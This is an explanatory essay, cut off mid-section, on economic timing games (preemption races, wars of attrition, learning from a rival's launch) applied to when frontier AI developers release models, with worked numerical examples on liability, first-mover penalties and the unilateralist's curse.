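# When fear of failing first makes firms wait instead of race: timing games and the release of frontier AI

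## What does it mean for firms to wait for each other instead of racing?

In economics, a timing game is a contest in which the main decision is when to act. Economists have used such games since the early 1980s to study how firms bring new technology to market. People usually describe competition in artificial intelligence as a race, which is one kind of timing game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, says that a company that delays a model for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In the opposite kind of timing game, every firm holds back and hopes that another will go first. This can happen when the first firm to launch bears most of the consequences of what goes wrong and its rivals can learn from the trouble by watching.

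If the makers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) ever wait for each other like this, competition sometimes slows them down, and a government might be able to strengthen that effect deliberately. But waiting also delays useful products, and the first firm to stop waiting may be the least careful one.

Suppose two firms, A and B, have each finished a new kind of product, such as an AI system that books travel and spends its customers' money. Each has tested its system and fixed the problems it found, but the system could still go badly wrong in public, with reporters and regulators watching. Every morning, each firm can launch or wait another day.

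### The sign of L minus F

The firm that launches first is the first mover, or leader, and the other is the follower. Steg (2015), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, sets the game up as follows. Each player picks a time to stop, which here means to launch, and the game ends as soon as one of them does. At every moment there are two payoffs to compare. *L* is what a firm can expect to earn if it alone launches now. *F* is what the other firm can then expect, given that it makes its best reply, whether that is to launch next week, next year or never. (A third payoff covers the case in which both launch at the same instant.)

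If *L* is larger than *F*, each firm wants to be first, and the firms are in a preemption game. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002), a survey of the field, describes the reasoning, which goes back to the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. Suppose a firm that was sure of being first would do best to launch on 1 June. If A plans to launch on 1 June, B does better by launching on 31 May. A then prefers 30 May, and the date keeps moving earlier until leading is worth no more than following. Both firms end up with the follower's payoff, because launching so early has eliminated the gain from being first.

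If *L* is smaller than *F*, each firm would rather its rival moved first, so they are in a waiting game. The standard model is the war of attrition, in which delay costs both sides and the one that holds out longer does better. Here, delay costs the firms money because a finished product earns nothing until it is released.

Whether it is better to lead or follow can change over time. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) notes that in many real markets nobody can tell in advance which will turn out better, and it models firms that may end up in either a race or a standoff as conditions change. A firm can also have reasons to move and to wait at the same time. In *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026), a player gains from holding out after its rival has moved but is penalized for moving last. So it is safer to say that firms are in a race or a standoff at a given moment than to describe the industry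 as always racing.

A first-mover advantage, meaning any lasting gain from releasing first, raises *L*. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, write it as *k*, the share of the market that an early entrant keeps after a rival joins. With two equal firms and no advantage, *k* would be one half. They expect *k* to be higher in AI, because early users supply data that improves the model and because users find it a nuisance to switch systems.

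The size of the first-mover advantage is unclear. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) credits OpenAI with an advantage from ChatGPT that lasted until the autumn of 2025, when Google's models overtook OpenAI's. The lead is much shorter for a single version of a model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly all the major developers. The typical frontier version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of what it lost. OpenRouter's buyers can switch models by changing a line of text, but big companies with a model built into their systems probably switch more slowly.

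When AI models become outdated quickly, a firm gains less by releasing first, but it also loses more by waiting. If rivals will overtake a model in three months, holding it back for those three months forfeits a large part of what it could have earned. Fast decay therefore doesn't settle whether firms are racing or waiting for each other.

### What the first firm pays for

The first-mover penalty reduces the gain from releasing first. It is any loss that is larger for the first firm to release than for firms that follow, and it has four parts.

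The plainest risk of going first is the direct loss when the product fails. The firm compensates people, withdraws the product and loses customers. Pioneers often fail. Hoppe cites work by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis on 50 markets, in which almost half of the pioneering firms did not survive. Earlier studies had made pioneers look better, partly because they left out the ones that had disappeared. But firms fail for many reasons, and only some of these failures had anything to do with being first. In *first mover advantage* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, Marvin Lieberman adds that researchers often disagree about which firm was first because they define the market differently.

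The next factor is informational spillover, the information that the leader hands to its rivals. The follower sees whether the product works, what customers do with it and where it breaks. Montgomery and Lieberman, in *First Movers Advantages*, describe the disadvantages of going first as essentially the advantages of coming later, and informational spillover is the clearest case. Even if the leader's own earnings don't fall, the spillover raises *F*, which changes the comparison just as much as a fall in those earnings would.

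Information can also speed up a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) looks at a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own model and must decide whether to warn the public. Advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a competitor who hears the warning also learns that the laboratory is probably further along than it had seemed, and may work faster in response. Being open again puts the laboratory at a disadvantage, but here it intensifies the race.

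Firms may also wait to avoid being a regulator's first case. When an agency has never dealt with a kind of product, someone has to work out which tests count and how much evidence is enough. Much of this burden falls on the first applicant, in staff time and months of delay, and later applicants can copy the answers. This argument is based on how approval works, and comparing first and later applicants would show whether the burden is large enough to matter. Regulation can also cause waiting by reducing the benefit of being first. Hoppe describes a 1992 model by Michael Riordan in which rules on prices and entry may slow adoption because they make it less attractive to move before a rival.

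The last part is blame, which tends to fall on whoever fails first. The best evidence comes from car recalls. *Hiding in the Herd* shows that they come in clusters, in which a leading recall sets off others. In an example from the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza business school, Ford announced a recall over leaky fuel tank valves on 21 August 2017, and Honda and Chrysler announced their own recalls within days. The stock market penalty for leading recalls was up to 67 percent larger than for the ones that followed. Recalling a car already on the road is a different decision from launching something new, but the idea that the second firm in trouble is punished less carries over.

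### A cost for everyone and a cost for the first

A risk or a rule that slows firms down does not necessarily make them wait for each other, as a little arithmetic shows. People often mention the first effect without asking about the second.

Suppose the leader can expect to earn $100 million and the follower $80 million, after accounting for the chance of failure. *L* minus *F* is $20 million, so the firms race. Now a government requires a safety test that takes six months and costs every firm $30 million. The payoffs fall to about $70 million and $50 million. Both firms launch six months later, but the difference is still $20 million, so each still wants to launch first.

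Suppose instead that the first firm pays 30 and the second pays only 5. The payoffs are now 70 and 75, so *L* minus *F* is −5 and each firm hopes the other will go first. Together the firms pay less than before (35 instead of 60), but now they wait for each other. They wait when the first firm pays more than the second by an amount larger than the original gain from leading.

Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, find the same separation in a fuller model, where the second firm to enter a market has lower costs than the first. In older models of this type, firms wait because keeping the option open is worth more than entering at once, a reason that would also apply to a firm with no competitor. When the second entrant has lower costs, a second, separate region of delay appears, in which firms stay out because each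 would rather enter second.

The distinction is less tidy than the arithmetic suggests, partly because a rule can treat all firms alike on paper and still fall mostly on the first to launch. Say that any firm whose product causes serious harm must pay $200 million, and that the chance of harm is 15 percent. The leader should expect to lose $30 million. If the two products would fail for the same reasons, the follower can watch the leader for a few months, launch only if nothing has gone wrong, and expect to pay nothing. In the model by Choi and colleagues, when two products carry identical risks, expected liability lowers the payoff of a firm that enters alone in the first period but does not appear in the payoff of the firm that waits. If the risks are unrelated, the follower learns nothing useful about its own product, and much of this difference disappears.

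The other reason is that a shared cost can change when firms want to enter. Hoppe reports her work with Ulrich Lehmann-Grube, in which both firms pay for research for as long as they keep improving their product. The firms race when research is cheap, but above a certain cost the game becomes a waiting game, even though both face the same price. The follower's entry date determines how long the leader has the market to itself, so anything that shifts that date can change *L* and *F* by different amounts. The simple rule therefore holds for costs that leave the follower's timing and knowledge roughly unchanged.

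### Release is not training

All of this concerns deployment, the release of a system to customers or the public. Training a model and using it inside the company are separate decisions, so a firm can race to develop a system while waiting to release it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI developers whose deployed systems trail their newest ones by a fixed lag. Each developer sees only what its rival has deployed, so a laboratory working at full speed may look slow from outside.

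Internal use also reduces what a developer loses by waiting. Choi and colleagues point to a feedback loop in which a laboratory with better in-house models makes faster progress on the next one. Unlike a drug company with an unsold pill, an AI developer can keep using a model it has not released to the public, so a delayed release is weak evidence that the company has slowed down more broadly.

Release also happens in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares a public release with a pre-release, in which people who defend computer systems get an AI model before attackers can. In the paper's analysis, the laboratory prefers the pre-release because defenders are protected by being ahead of attackers. For the first-mover penalty, the relevant date is when a failure could become public. A trial with a few chosen partners usually comes before that, though a bad enough accident in a trial would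 also make the news.

### How to recognise waiting in a real case

A firm that delays may not be waiting for its rivals. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, existed in 1949, but the first major American producer didn't adopt it until 1964. Rivals waiting for each other could explain the lag, but Hoppe also describes work by Ulrich Doraszelski that suggests another possible reason. Firms can benefit from waiting until a new technology has improved enough to be worth buying.

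Three signs together would make a case that a firm was waiting: its product was ready, it held the product back for fear of a public failure, and it launched soon after a rival did.

A firm can hold back a product only if it is ready to release. Readiness is hard to judge, because a firm that expects to go second has less reason to hurry to finish. It is even harder to judge whether a firm delayed out of fear. A company whose product is late has an incentive to call the delay prudence, so a memo written at the time should count for more than a later interview. Fear alone would not show that a firm was waiting for a rival, because a monopolist can also be cautious.

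A launch soon after a rival's launch links the firm's delay to that rival, but it is weak evidence of waiting on its own. Zhang and colleagues find that comparable rival models arrive almost continuously, so nearly any AI release comes soon after another firm's. The loser of a close race also launches just after the winner. A firm that follows slowly may still have been waiting, since in the model by Dai and colleagues the follower enters immediately after the leader only when demand is very high.

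A delay that shows these signs may still have a more ordinary cause. The product may not have worked well enough yet, a regulator may have refused permission, or the firm may have been short of money or, in AI, of the computing power to serve millions of users. Depending on the cause, the delay would end with a fix, an approval, a funding round or a delivery of chips. If the firm launched when one of those arrived, the rival's launch was probably a coincidence. If nothing changed except that a competitor went first, the better explanation is that the firm was waiting for a rival to launch.

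The follower's response to the leader's trouble also helps show why it waited. A firm that was waiting for information should stay out after a rival's failure, at least if its own product is similar. A firm that mainly feared blame might instead enter soon after the first failure, much as carmakers' recalls cluster after the first one.

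## How long does a standoff last, and which firm gives in first?

Economists use the war of attrition to work out how long firms will wait for each other, but the model came from biology. John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars, bargaining and firms deciding whether to leave a shrinking market. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, found all the equilibria of the two-player version. (An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player could do better by changing only its own.)

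The meaning of giving in depends on the application. In a shrinking market, the firm that gives in leaves, whereas in a standoff over release, it launches. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the players are developers of a dangerous technology such as advanced AI, and giving in means halting development, because going further might cause a disaster that ends everyone's profits. If each developer learns of its rival's halt only after a delay, each wants to stop second, and they may both continue past the point where they would otherwise have stopped. This kind of standoff advances the technology, while one over release delays a product, and a laboratory could be in both at once.

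### The average wait between two equal firms

Suppose that A and B are identical, that following (*F*) is worth more than leading (*L*), and that each firm loses *c* for every month it holds its product back. The gap, *F* − *L*, is what a firm gains if its rival goes first.

If the standoff lasts at all, neither firm can know when the other will launch. Suppose B knew that A would launch on 1 June. B would wait. Delay would then only hurt A, which was going to launch first anyway, so A would do better to launch today. Similarly, Levin (2004) argues in *Wars of Attrition* that a player who is sure to run out of resources by a certain date will lose, and should give up at the beginning.

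The model does determine how likely each firm is to move. Let *h* be B's hazard rate, the chance per month that B launches, given that nobody has launched yet. If A waits for a short time *dt*, it pays *c* × *dt*. With probability *h* × *dt*, B launches in that time and A gains the gap. These two amounts have to be equal. If waiting were better, A would never launch, and B would have no reason to hold out. If launching were better, A would launch immediately. So

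*h* = *c* / (*F* − *L*).

A's hazard rate is the same, by the same reasoning. The chance per month that one of them moves is therefore 2*h*, and the average wait for the first launch is

(*F* − *L*) / 2*c*.

Suppose *L* is $100 million, *F* is $160 million and waiting costs each firm $5 million a month. The gap between *L* and *F* is $60 million, so each firm has about a one-in-twelve chance of launching in any month, and the average wait until the first launch is 6 months. If the gap doubles to $120 million, the wait doubles to 12 months. Halving the cost of waiting has the same effect, which matters for AI developers because they can lower that cost by using an unreleased model internally. A cost that falls equally on leader and follower doesn't change the gap, so it doesn't change the wait.

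The lengths of these standoffs vary widely around the average. Half would end in a little over four months, but about one in seven would last more than a year. Because the hazard rate is constant, a standoff that has lasted a year has the same expected time remaining as one that has just begun.

Waiting also uses up everything the firms hoped to gain from it. Each firm has an even chance of being the follower, so its average payoff before the cost of waiting is 130. Six months of waiting costs it 30, which leaves 100, the same as it would have earned by launching on the first day. The firms would do better to toss a coin and have the loser launch at once. If a penalty of 60 reduces *L* to 40, the gap doubles and each firm's expected payoff falls to 40. Both firms are then worse off by 60, although only one of them ever pays the penalty.

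Managers can be modeled as launching at random if their launches depend on things the rival can't see, such as an internal test result or an argument on the board. They don't have to randomize deliberately.

### More than two firms

With *n* firms, any of a firm's *n* − 1 rivals could end the wait by launching. A firm is willing to wait or launch when (*n* − 1) × *h* × (*F* − *L*) equals *c*, so each firm's hazard rate falls as the number of rivals grows. Adding up the rates of all *n* firms gives an average wait of

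((*n* − 1) / *n*) × (*F* − *L*) / *c*.

With the same payoffs as before, five firms would wait 9.6 months on average. Each has only about a 2 percent chance of launching in a given month, compared with 8 percent with two firms. The average never goes above 12 months, however many firms there are. The formula assumes that a single launch frees everyone else and that following is worth as much with four followers as with one. If followers have to split the market, *F* falls as firms are added, and the wait may not grow.

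Suppose that the public accepts a new kind of product only when three of the five firms are selling it. Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, study standoffs like this, in which several players have to give in. They find that when players stop paying once they have given in, all the necessary moves except the last happen immediately. In the example, the two firms with the smallest gaps would launch immediately, and the other three would then wait for one more to launch. A firm that expects to be among the first three anyway gains nothing by paying to delay. Klemperer (2000), in *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory*, acknowledges that this can't literally happen, since firms can't instantly find out which of them have the smallest gaps, but it is the limit of what happens in more realistic games.

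The result changes if the early movers keep losing money until enough others have joined them. Klemperer and Bulow's example is a contest over a technical standard, in which everyone loses money until the industry settles on one. When each firm gives in then doesn't depend on how many others have to. An AI firm that launched early and had to keep answering regulators' questions until its rivals launched would be somewhere between these cases.

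### Unequal firms and an odd result

So far the firms have been identical. Now suppose A is a large company with a gap of 120 and B is a smaller one with a gap of 60. Each still loses 5 a month by waiting.

The formula implies that A goes first two times out of three, even though A has more to lose by doing so. Each firm's hazard rate has to be the one that keeps the other firm willing to wait, so it depends on the other firm's gap. A's rate is therefore 5/60, or one in 12, and B's is 5/120, or one in 24. If a government raised the penalty on A alone, B would slow down and A's behavior wouldn't change.

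Levin gets the same two-thirds from a similar example and calls it strange. The mathematics is right, but there are good reasons to doubt that firms behave this way. Hendricks and colleagues show that when the contest has a final date, the equilibrium with random timing usually requires the two firms' payoffs to match in a way that is likely only if the firms are alike. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, find that the drawn-out standoff disappears when players' payoffs vary randomly while they wait and the players would get different amounts from giving in.

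The game also has simpler equilibria, in which one firm launches immediately, the other never goes first, and no time is wasted. If B is convinced that A will hold out forever, B should launch today, and if B is going to launch today, A loses nothing by planning to hold out forever. The same reasoning works with the firms swapped, so we can't determine from the model alone which one goes first.

One way to predict who gives in first is to assume the game has an end. In *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) ask who will do a job that everyone wants done and nobody wants to do. Any player could be the one who volunteers immediately if they can all wait forever, but only one outcome is possible if the benefits of the job run out at some date.

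To see why, suppose that the firms' products will be obsolete in 24 months and that each product will earn $5 million a month once either firm has launched. Going first costs A an extra $40 million and B an extra $20 million. A needs eight months of sales to recover its extra cost, so it won't go first after month 16. B needs only four months, so it would go first until month 20. From month 16, B knows that A won't go first, so B has to launch if it wants to earn anything. A can work this out too, so in the months before month 16 it prefers to wait for B, and B has to launch in those months as well. The same reasoning repeats back to the first day, when B launches.

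Bilodeau and Slivinski find that, other things being equal, the volunteer is the player who has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, is the most impatient, or will enjoy the benefits for longest. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so an end date is realistic for AI. But the argument relies on the strong assumptions that each firm knows the other's costs and trusts it to reason backward through every step.

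### What a little uncertainty changes

Levin reaches a similar answer by assuming that each firm sees a small chance that the other will never go first. If that chance is 1 percent, the equilibrium in the example with gaps of 120 and 60 becomes unique, and B launches on the first day with a probability of 90 percent. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the probability rises to 99 percent. The longer a firm holds out, the more its rival suspects that it will never go first, and A builds this reputation faster than B does. B would therefore be likely to lose a long standoff, so it usually launches right away.

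Firms may also be unsure how much their rivals stand to lose. In *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) studied volunteers who all value a public good equally but have different private costs of providing it. According to Bilodeau and Slivinski's summary, people with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost volunteers first and thereby reveals it. For firms, this means the one with the smallest gap launches first, as one would expect, unlike in the odd result above.

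Levin gives a formula for the waiting times. Suppose each firm knows its own gap, but its rivals know only that the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120. With two firms and the same waiting cost of 5 a month, a firm with a gap of 30 plans to wait about a month, one with a gap of 60 between four and five months, and one with a gap of 90 about fifteen months. The average wait for the first launch is 4 months, compared with 6 when both firms are known to have a gap of 60.

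A result explained by Klemperer makes these averages easier to calculate. Under fairly general conditions, the total that the players waste by waiting equals what an auctioneer would expect to collect by selling them the same prizes. The table compares different numbers of firms using this result.

| Number of firms | Average wait if every gap is 60 and everyone knows it | Average wait if gaps are private and range from 0 to 120 |
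|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 3 | 8.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 2.0 months |

More competitors lengthen a standoff between identical firms. When the firms differ, adding enough of them shortens it, because a larger group probably includes a firm with almost nothing to lose. Without such a firm, for example if gaps ranged only from 40 to 80, the average wait would again grow with the number of firms, from 5.3 months for two to 7.5 for five. Whether a crowded industry waits longer therefore depends largely on its least exposed firm, and an industry that is easy to enter will probably have one that is hardly exposed.

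In these examples, rivals start with the same beliefs about each other. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, instead studies a contest in which everyone expects one player to value winning more. To rule out threats to hold out forever that a player loses nothing by making, Myatt adds a small disturbance, such as a tiny chance that a player is unable to quit. The player expected to value winning less then gives in almost at once, even if that player actually values it more, so which firm gives in first depends more on what rivals believe about each other than on how much each values winning.

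A company with a reputation for caution could therefore get a rival to release first, even if a scandal wouldn't hurt the cautious company especially badly. This gives companies a reason to talk about how much a scandal would hurt them, so everyone else has reason to discount such talk a little.

Myatt also concludes that the war of attrition can't explain long delays by itself, because a firm that looks clearly weaker gives in at once. This result requires the disturbance to be very small. With a larger one, the weaker firm leaves quickly but not instantly, and firms that look nearly equal do fight. For technology firms, this suggests that a standoff lasts many months only if the firms look about equally exposed or have another reason to wait, such as the chance to learn from a rival's result.

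### The firm with the least to lose

In most of these versions, the firm with the smallest gap relative to its cost of waiting goes first. That seems reassuring in Bliss and Nalebuff's setting, where the volunteer is the person who can do the job at the lowest cost. But a firm can have little to lose for several reasons, some of which are bad for everyone else.

The firm that gives in first may be the newer one. When an established company's product fails in public, customers may stop trusting its other products, and regulators may look harder at all of them. A newcomer has no other products to damage. It often has no other income, so each month of waiting hurts it more. People usually have something like this in mind when they contrast Google with OpenAI in 2022.

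A newcomer worth $50 million can't lose more than $50 million from a failed launch, while an established firm can lose many times that and still be in business. The newcomer does have more to lose as a share of what it owns, since it may not survive the failure. Its founders may also care about the company far more than its price suggests, in which case they will be more careful than the model predicts.

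A firm may also be too poor to pay for the harm it causes. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A court can order a company with $20 million to pay $200 million, but the company can pay only $20 million, so raising the penalty above that amount has no further effect on it.

Suppose the payoffs are still $100 million for leading and $80 million for following, but the leader now faces a 15 percent chance of a $200 million liability that a follower can avoid by watching. A wealthy firm expects to lose $30 million by going first, which makes leading worth $70 million, so it is in a waiting game. A firm with only $20 million can lose no more than that, so it expects to lose $3 million. Leading is still worth $97 million to this firm, so it is in a race and wants to launch immediately. If the liability arose, its victims would get a tenth of what they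 were owed. Bliss and Nalebuff's result is good news only when the volunteer's cost is low because the job is cheap, whereas the poor firm's cost is low because other people bear most of it.

The third possibility is that the firm underestimates the risk. If a wealthy firm thinks the chance of an accident is 2 percent when it is really 15 percent, it expects to lose 4 instead of 30, so it launches. To outsiders, it looks just like the firm that can't pay, although it will pay in full if there is an accident.

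At least one such mistake becomes more likely as the number of firms grows. Suppose five firms have the same unsafe product and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent. With ten firms, that chance is 65 percent. For five firms to have only a 10 percent chance of a release, each would have to make the mistake only about 2 percent of the time.

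The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits or underestimates the harm. The curse doesn't require bad motives or unusual carelessness. The 41 percent figure assumes that firms make mistakes independently, but firms that rely on similar tests and read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes. At the extreme, either all of them make the mistake or none does, and the chance of a release falls back to 10 percent.

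A firm could correct for the curse by asking why nobody else has launched. If four capable competitors are all holding back similar products, perhaps they know something it doesn't. But a waiting game makes this evidence hard to interpret, because the competitors may believe the product is fairly safe and be holding back only because they want someone else to go first. An optimistic firm can easily assume this is the explanation, and it may be right.

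### When waiting earns money

Waiting may not be expensive for a company whose older product still sells well, particularly if the new product would take customers from the old one, although all of these models assume that it is. *A Reverse War of Attrition* covers this situation. Each firm earns money while it waits, but only by using up a stock of something, such as old inventory, the remaining life of a machine or reserved computing capacity. It also has a reason not to wait too long, because it incurs the penalty for moving last as soon as its rival has moved.

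In the main example, two shops sell the same item after its wholesale price has gone up. Each still has stock bought at the old price. When one shop raises its price, customers go to the other, which sells more but runs out of stock sooner and may have to turn people away.

Suppose that two firms each earn $10 million a month from an older product that will be worthless in 24 months. When one firm moves, the other loses $60 million, but the older product's earnings don't change. A firm gains $10 million by waiting another month, and to offset that gain, the chance that its rival moves in that month, as judged from the start, has to be one in six. Each firm therefore picks a date at random from the last six months. Neither moves before month 18, and the first move comes at month 20 on average. If the loss from being left behind were $120 million, the firms would start moving at month 12. A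 bigger penalty for going last therefore shortens the wait, whereas in the ordinary war of attrition a bigger penalty for going first lengthens it.

This model fits two incumbents that both have a profitable older product and expect to replace it eventually. It fits an incumbent facing a newcomer less well, because it assumes two identical firms and the newcomer has no older product to sell. If the incumbent earns money by waiting and would also rather follow than lead, it never has a reason to go first. The newcomer loses money by waiting, so it should launch at once.

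The model also assumes that a rival's move doesn't reduce what the waiting firm earns. This makes sense for the shops, because the one that keeps the old price becomes the cheaper of the two. But a rival's new technology is more likely to take customers from the older product, and the calculation would then need to be changed.

A bigger problem in applying the model to AI is its assumption that each firm picks its date at the start and keeps to it even if its rival moves first. *A Reverse War of Attrition* defends this assumption for firms that have booked a maintenance crew or agreed a promotion with suppliers, since changing the date would be costly. But if changing it costs nothing, the solution may no longer hold. Once its rival has moved, a firm has already taken the loss from being last, and its older product may still be earning money, so it may want to wait longer than it had planned.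 AI developers watch each other closely and can usually move a release by days or weeks at little cost. A model with fixed dates doesn't describe a developer that brings its release forward because a competitor has just launched.

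## When does doubt about safety turn a race into a waiting game?

So far, we have taken *L* and *F* as given. Doubt about safety can push *F* above *L*, because a follower can learn just by watching the leader's launch. To see how much doubt this takes, we start with a race in which there is none.

### Racing for a technology that works

In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) studied two firms that use the same production method when a cheaper one appears. The firm that switches first can take a lot of profit from its rival, but switching gets cheaper over time, which gives both firms a reason to wait.

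Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a month with the old method. If only one has switched, it earns $16 million and its rival earns $8 million. Once both have switched, each earns $12 million. Switching therefore adds $6 million a month for the first firm (16 minus 10) but only $4 million for the second (12 minus 8). A firm should switch once this gain exceeds the saving from delaying the purchase another month. That saving starts large and shrinks over time, so the first firm switches when it falls to $6 million and the second when it falls to $4 million.

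Identical firms with no doubts about a new technology can still adopt it at different times. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, found that this happens even with infinitely many firms. So a gap between two launches doesn't show that the second firm was waiting to learn something.

In Reinganum's model, firms commit to their adoption dates at the start, and the first to adopt earns more. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let firms change their plans, which produces the preemption race described earlier. But competition doesn't always produce a race, even when there is no doubt about the technology. They found that if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms can adopt late together, which is the best they can do as a pair.

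Some evidence suggests that firms do race in this way. Hoppe cites David Genesove's study of American daily newspapers, which were adopting offset presses in the mid-1960s. Where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, so having a rival seems to have sped up adoption. But safety was not a major concern with printing presses.

### A rival's launch as a test

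Doubt can make a firm wait even if it has no rivals. In a 1982 model by Richard Jensen, which Hoppe describes, a single firm receives a stream of good and bad signals about a new technology and adopts it once its confidence passes a certain level. Jensen later found that a firm that can gather more information requires more confidence before adopting and tends to adopt later.

Doubt can produce a waiting game only if a rival's launch helps resolve it. Hoppe-Wewetzer (2000), in *Second-mover advantages in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty*, added this condition to Fudenberg and Tirole's model of a race. The new technology raises profits with probability *p* and otherwise does not raise them. Both firms know *p*, and as soon as one adopts the technology, everyone learns whether it raises profits. The 2002 survey by Hoppe, the same author, summarizes the model.

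The follower therefore never pays for a technology that fails. If *p* is 1, the firms race as before. As *p* falls, leading loses value faster than following does, because the leader pays for the technology whether or not it works. Below a threshold, following is worth more than leading, and the race turns into a waiting game.

If *p* drops from just above the threshold to just below it, both firms can make more money, even though the technology has become less promising. An example with invented numbers shows how.

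Suppose the best date for a leader to adopt is 1 June. Adopting then costs $59 million and brings in $200 million if the technology works. The follower makes $100 million after costs if it works and nothing otherwise. When *p* is 60 percent, leading on 1 June is worth $61 million (120 minus 59) and following is worth $60 million. Each firm wants to adopt just before the other, so the date moves earlier. Suppose it stops moving at 1 January. Adopting then costs $90 million and brings in $225 million if the technology works, so leading is worth $45 million. The value of following also falls to $45 million, because the leader has had longer to take the follower's customers.

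If *p* falls to 58 percent, leading on 1 June is worth 57 and following is worth 58. A firm that expects its rival to adopt on 1 June no longer has any reason to adopt earlier. One firm therefore adopts on that date and the other follows, and both earn over a quarter more than they did when the technology looked safer. If each delays in the hope that the other will go first, this war of attrition can use up only the difference between 57 and 58, so each still earns about 57.

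The improvement happens only once, and profits fall again if *p* keeps falling. Still, a little extra fear can raise competing firms' profits by ending a race that was costing them more than the fear does.

Hoppe describes another model in which firms keep searching for improvements and can watch each other. A firm with a rival may wait for better odds than a monopolist would, even when going first brings a large advantage. This is partly because it earns less from the new technology than a monopolist would, so it gives up less by waiting. In a 1992 model by Kenneth Hendricks, uncertainty about how capable the rival is also delays the first move.

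### Waits that never end and waits that end in a rush

In the standoffs of the previous section, someone always launches eventually. Mariotti (1992), in *Unused Innovations*, found that when firms learn from each other, there is a chance that nobody ever adopts a new technology, even though adopting would be worthwhile on average for any one of them. The first adoption reveals the technology's quality to everyone, so each firm wants another to go first. The more firms there are, the less likely each is to adopt in a given period, as in the basic war of attrition.

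One launch may also leave some doubt. Kapur (1995), in *Technological Diffusion with Social Learning*, studied firms that learn a little from each adoption. After each one, the remaining firms revise their opinion of the technology and begin a new waiting contest, so identical firms adopt one after another, with pauses in between.

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, left out rivalry. No firm's profit depends on what the others do, so no firm gains customers by being early. The firms still wait for each other, because each has private information that its decision to invest reveals to the rest.

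A two-firm example shows why. It adds numbers to a case from *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University. The market for a new product is equally likely to be good or bad. A launch costs $60 million and brings in $100 million if the market is good and nothing if it is bad. Each firm has run a private trial, which is encouraging 70 percent of the time in a good market and 30 percent of the time in a bad one.

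A firm with an encouraging trial puts the chance of a good market at 70 percent, so a launch is worth 10. If it knew the rival's trial was encouraging too, it would put the chance at 84 percent, and a launch would be worth about 24. If it knew the rival's trial was discouraging, the two results would cancel out and a launch would lose 10.

A firm can learn about its rival's trial by waiting, since a rival with a discouraging trial won't launch. But if waiting were always better, both firms would wait and neither would learn anything. If a one-period delay reduces the value of a launch by a tenth, then in equilibrium a firm with an encouraging trial launches at once with 78 percent probability. If it waits and sees no launch from its rival, it concludes that the rival's trial was probably discouraging and gives up.

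When both trials are encouraging, there is about a 5 percent chance that both firms wait, each draws the wrong conclusion from the other's silence, and the product never appears. On average, each firm with an encouraging trial makes 10, the same as if it couldn't see its rival. The losses from delay and from wrongly giving up cancel out the benefit of learning from the rival.

Chamley and Gale find that when there are many firms, very few invest for a long time, and then investment either surges or collapses. It surges if slightly more firms than expected invest early, because the others soon become confident and rush in, and it collapses if too few do, because the others drop the idea. Adding more firms only increases the number that delay. According to the Ohio State notes, when firms lose almost nothing by waiting, they almost never rush into a bad investment, because they wait until they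 are nearly sure, but they may abandon a good one.

Firms in this model learn from a rival's decision to launch, whereas in Hoppe's they learn from the result. In practice, a firm that launches a few days after its rival can't have learned much from the result about whether the product is safe, but it may have learned from the launch that the rival thought it was.

### Two AI developers with doubts about their products

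Choi and colleagues combine a first-mover advantage with learning from a rival, and they also let firms run their own tests. Two identical firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. There are two periods. Each firm chooses whether to launch in the first period or hold back and test, and a firm that holds back can still launch in the second. The model uses these quantities:

- λ is the chance that a product is unsafe.
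- β is the accuracy of testing, meaning the chance that a test catches an unsafe product. A safe product never fails the test, so a failure is conclusive but a pass is not.
- ρ is the correlation between the two products' risks. At 0 they are unrelated. At 1, either both products are safe or both are unsafe.
- *L* is the liability that a firm pays if it sells an unsafe product alone. (Up to now, *L* has meant the payoff from leading. From here to the end of this section it means liability.)
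- *k*, as before, is the early entrant's market share once a rival has joined, between one half and one.
- δ is the weight that firms give to second-period profits.

The chance that both products are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), and the chance that both are unsafe is λ² + ρλ(1 − λ).

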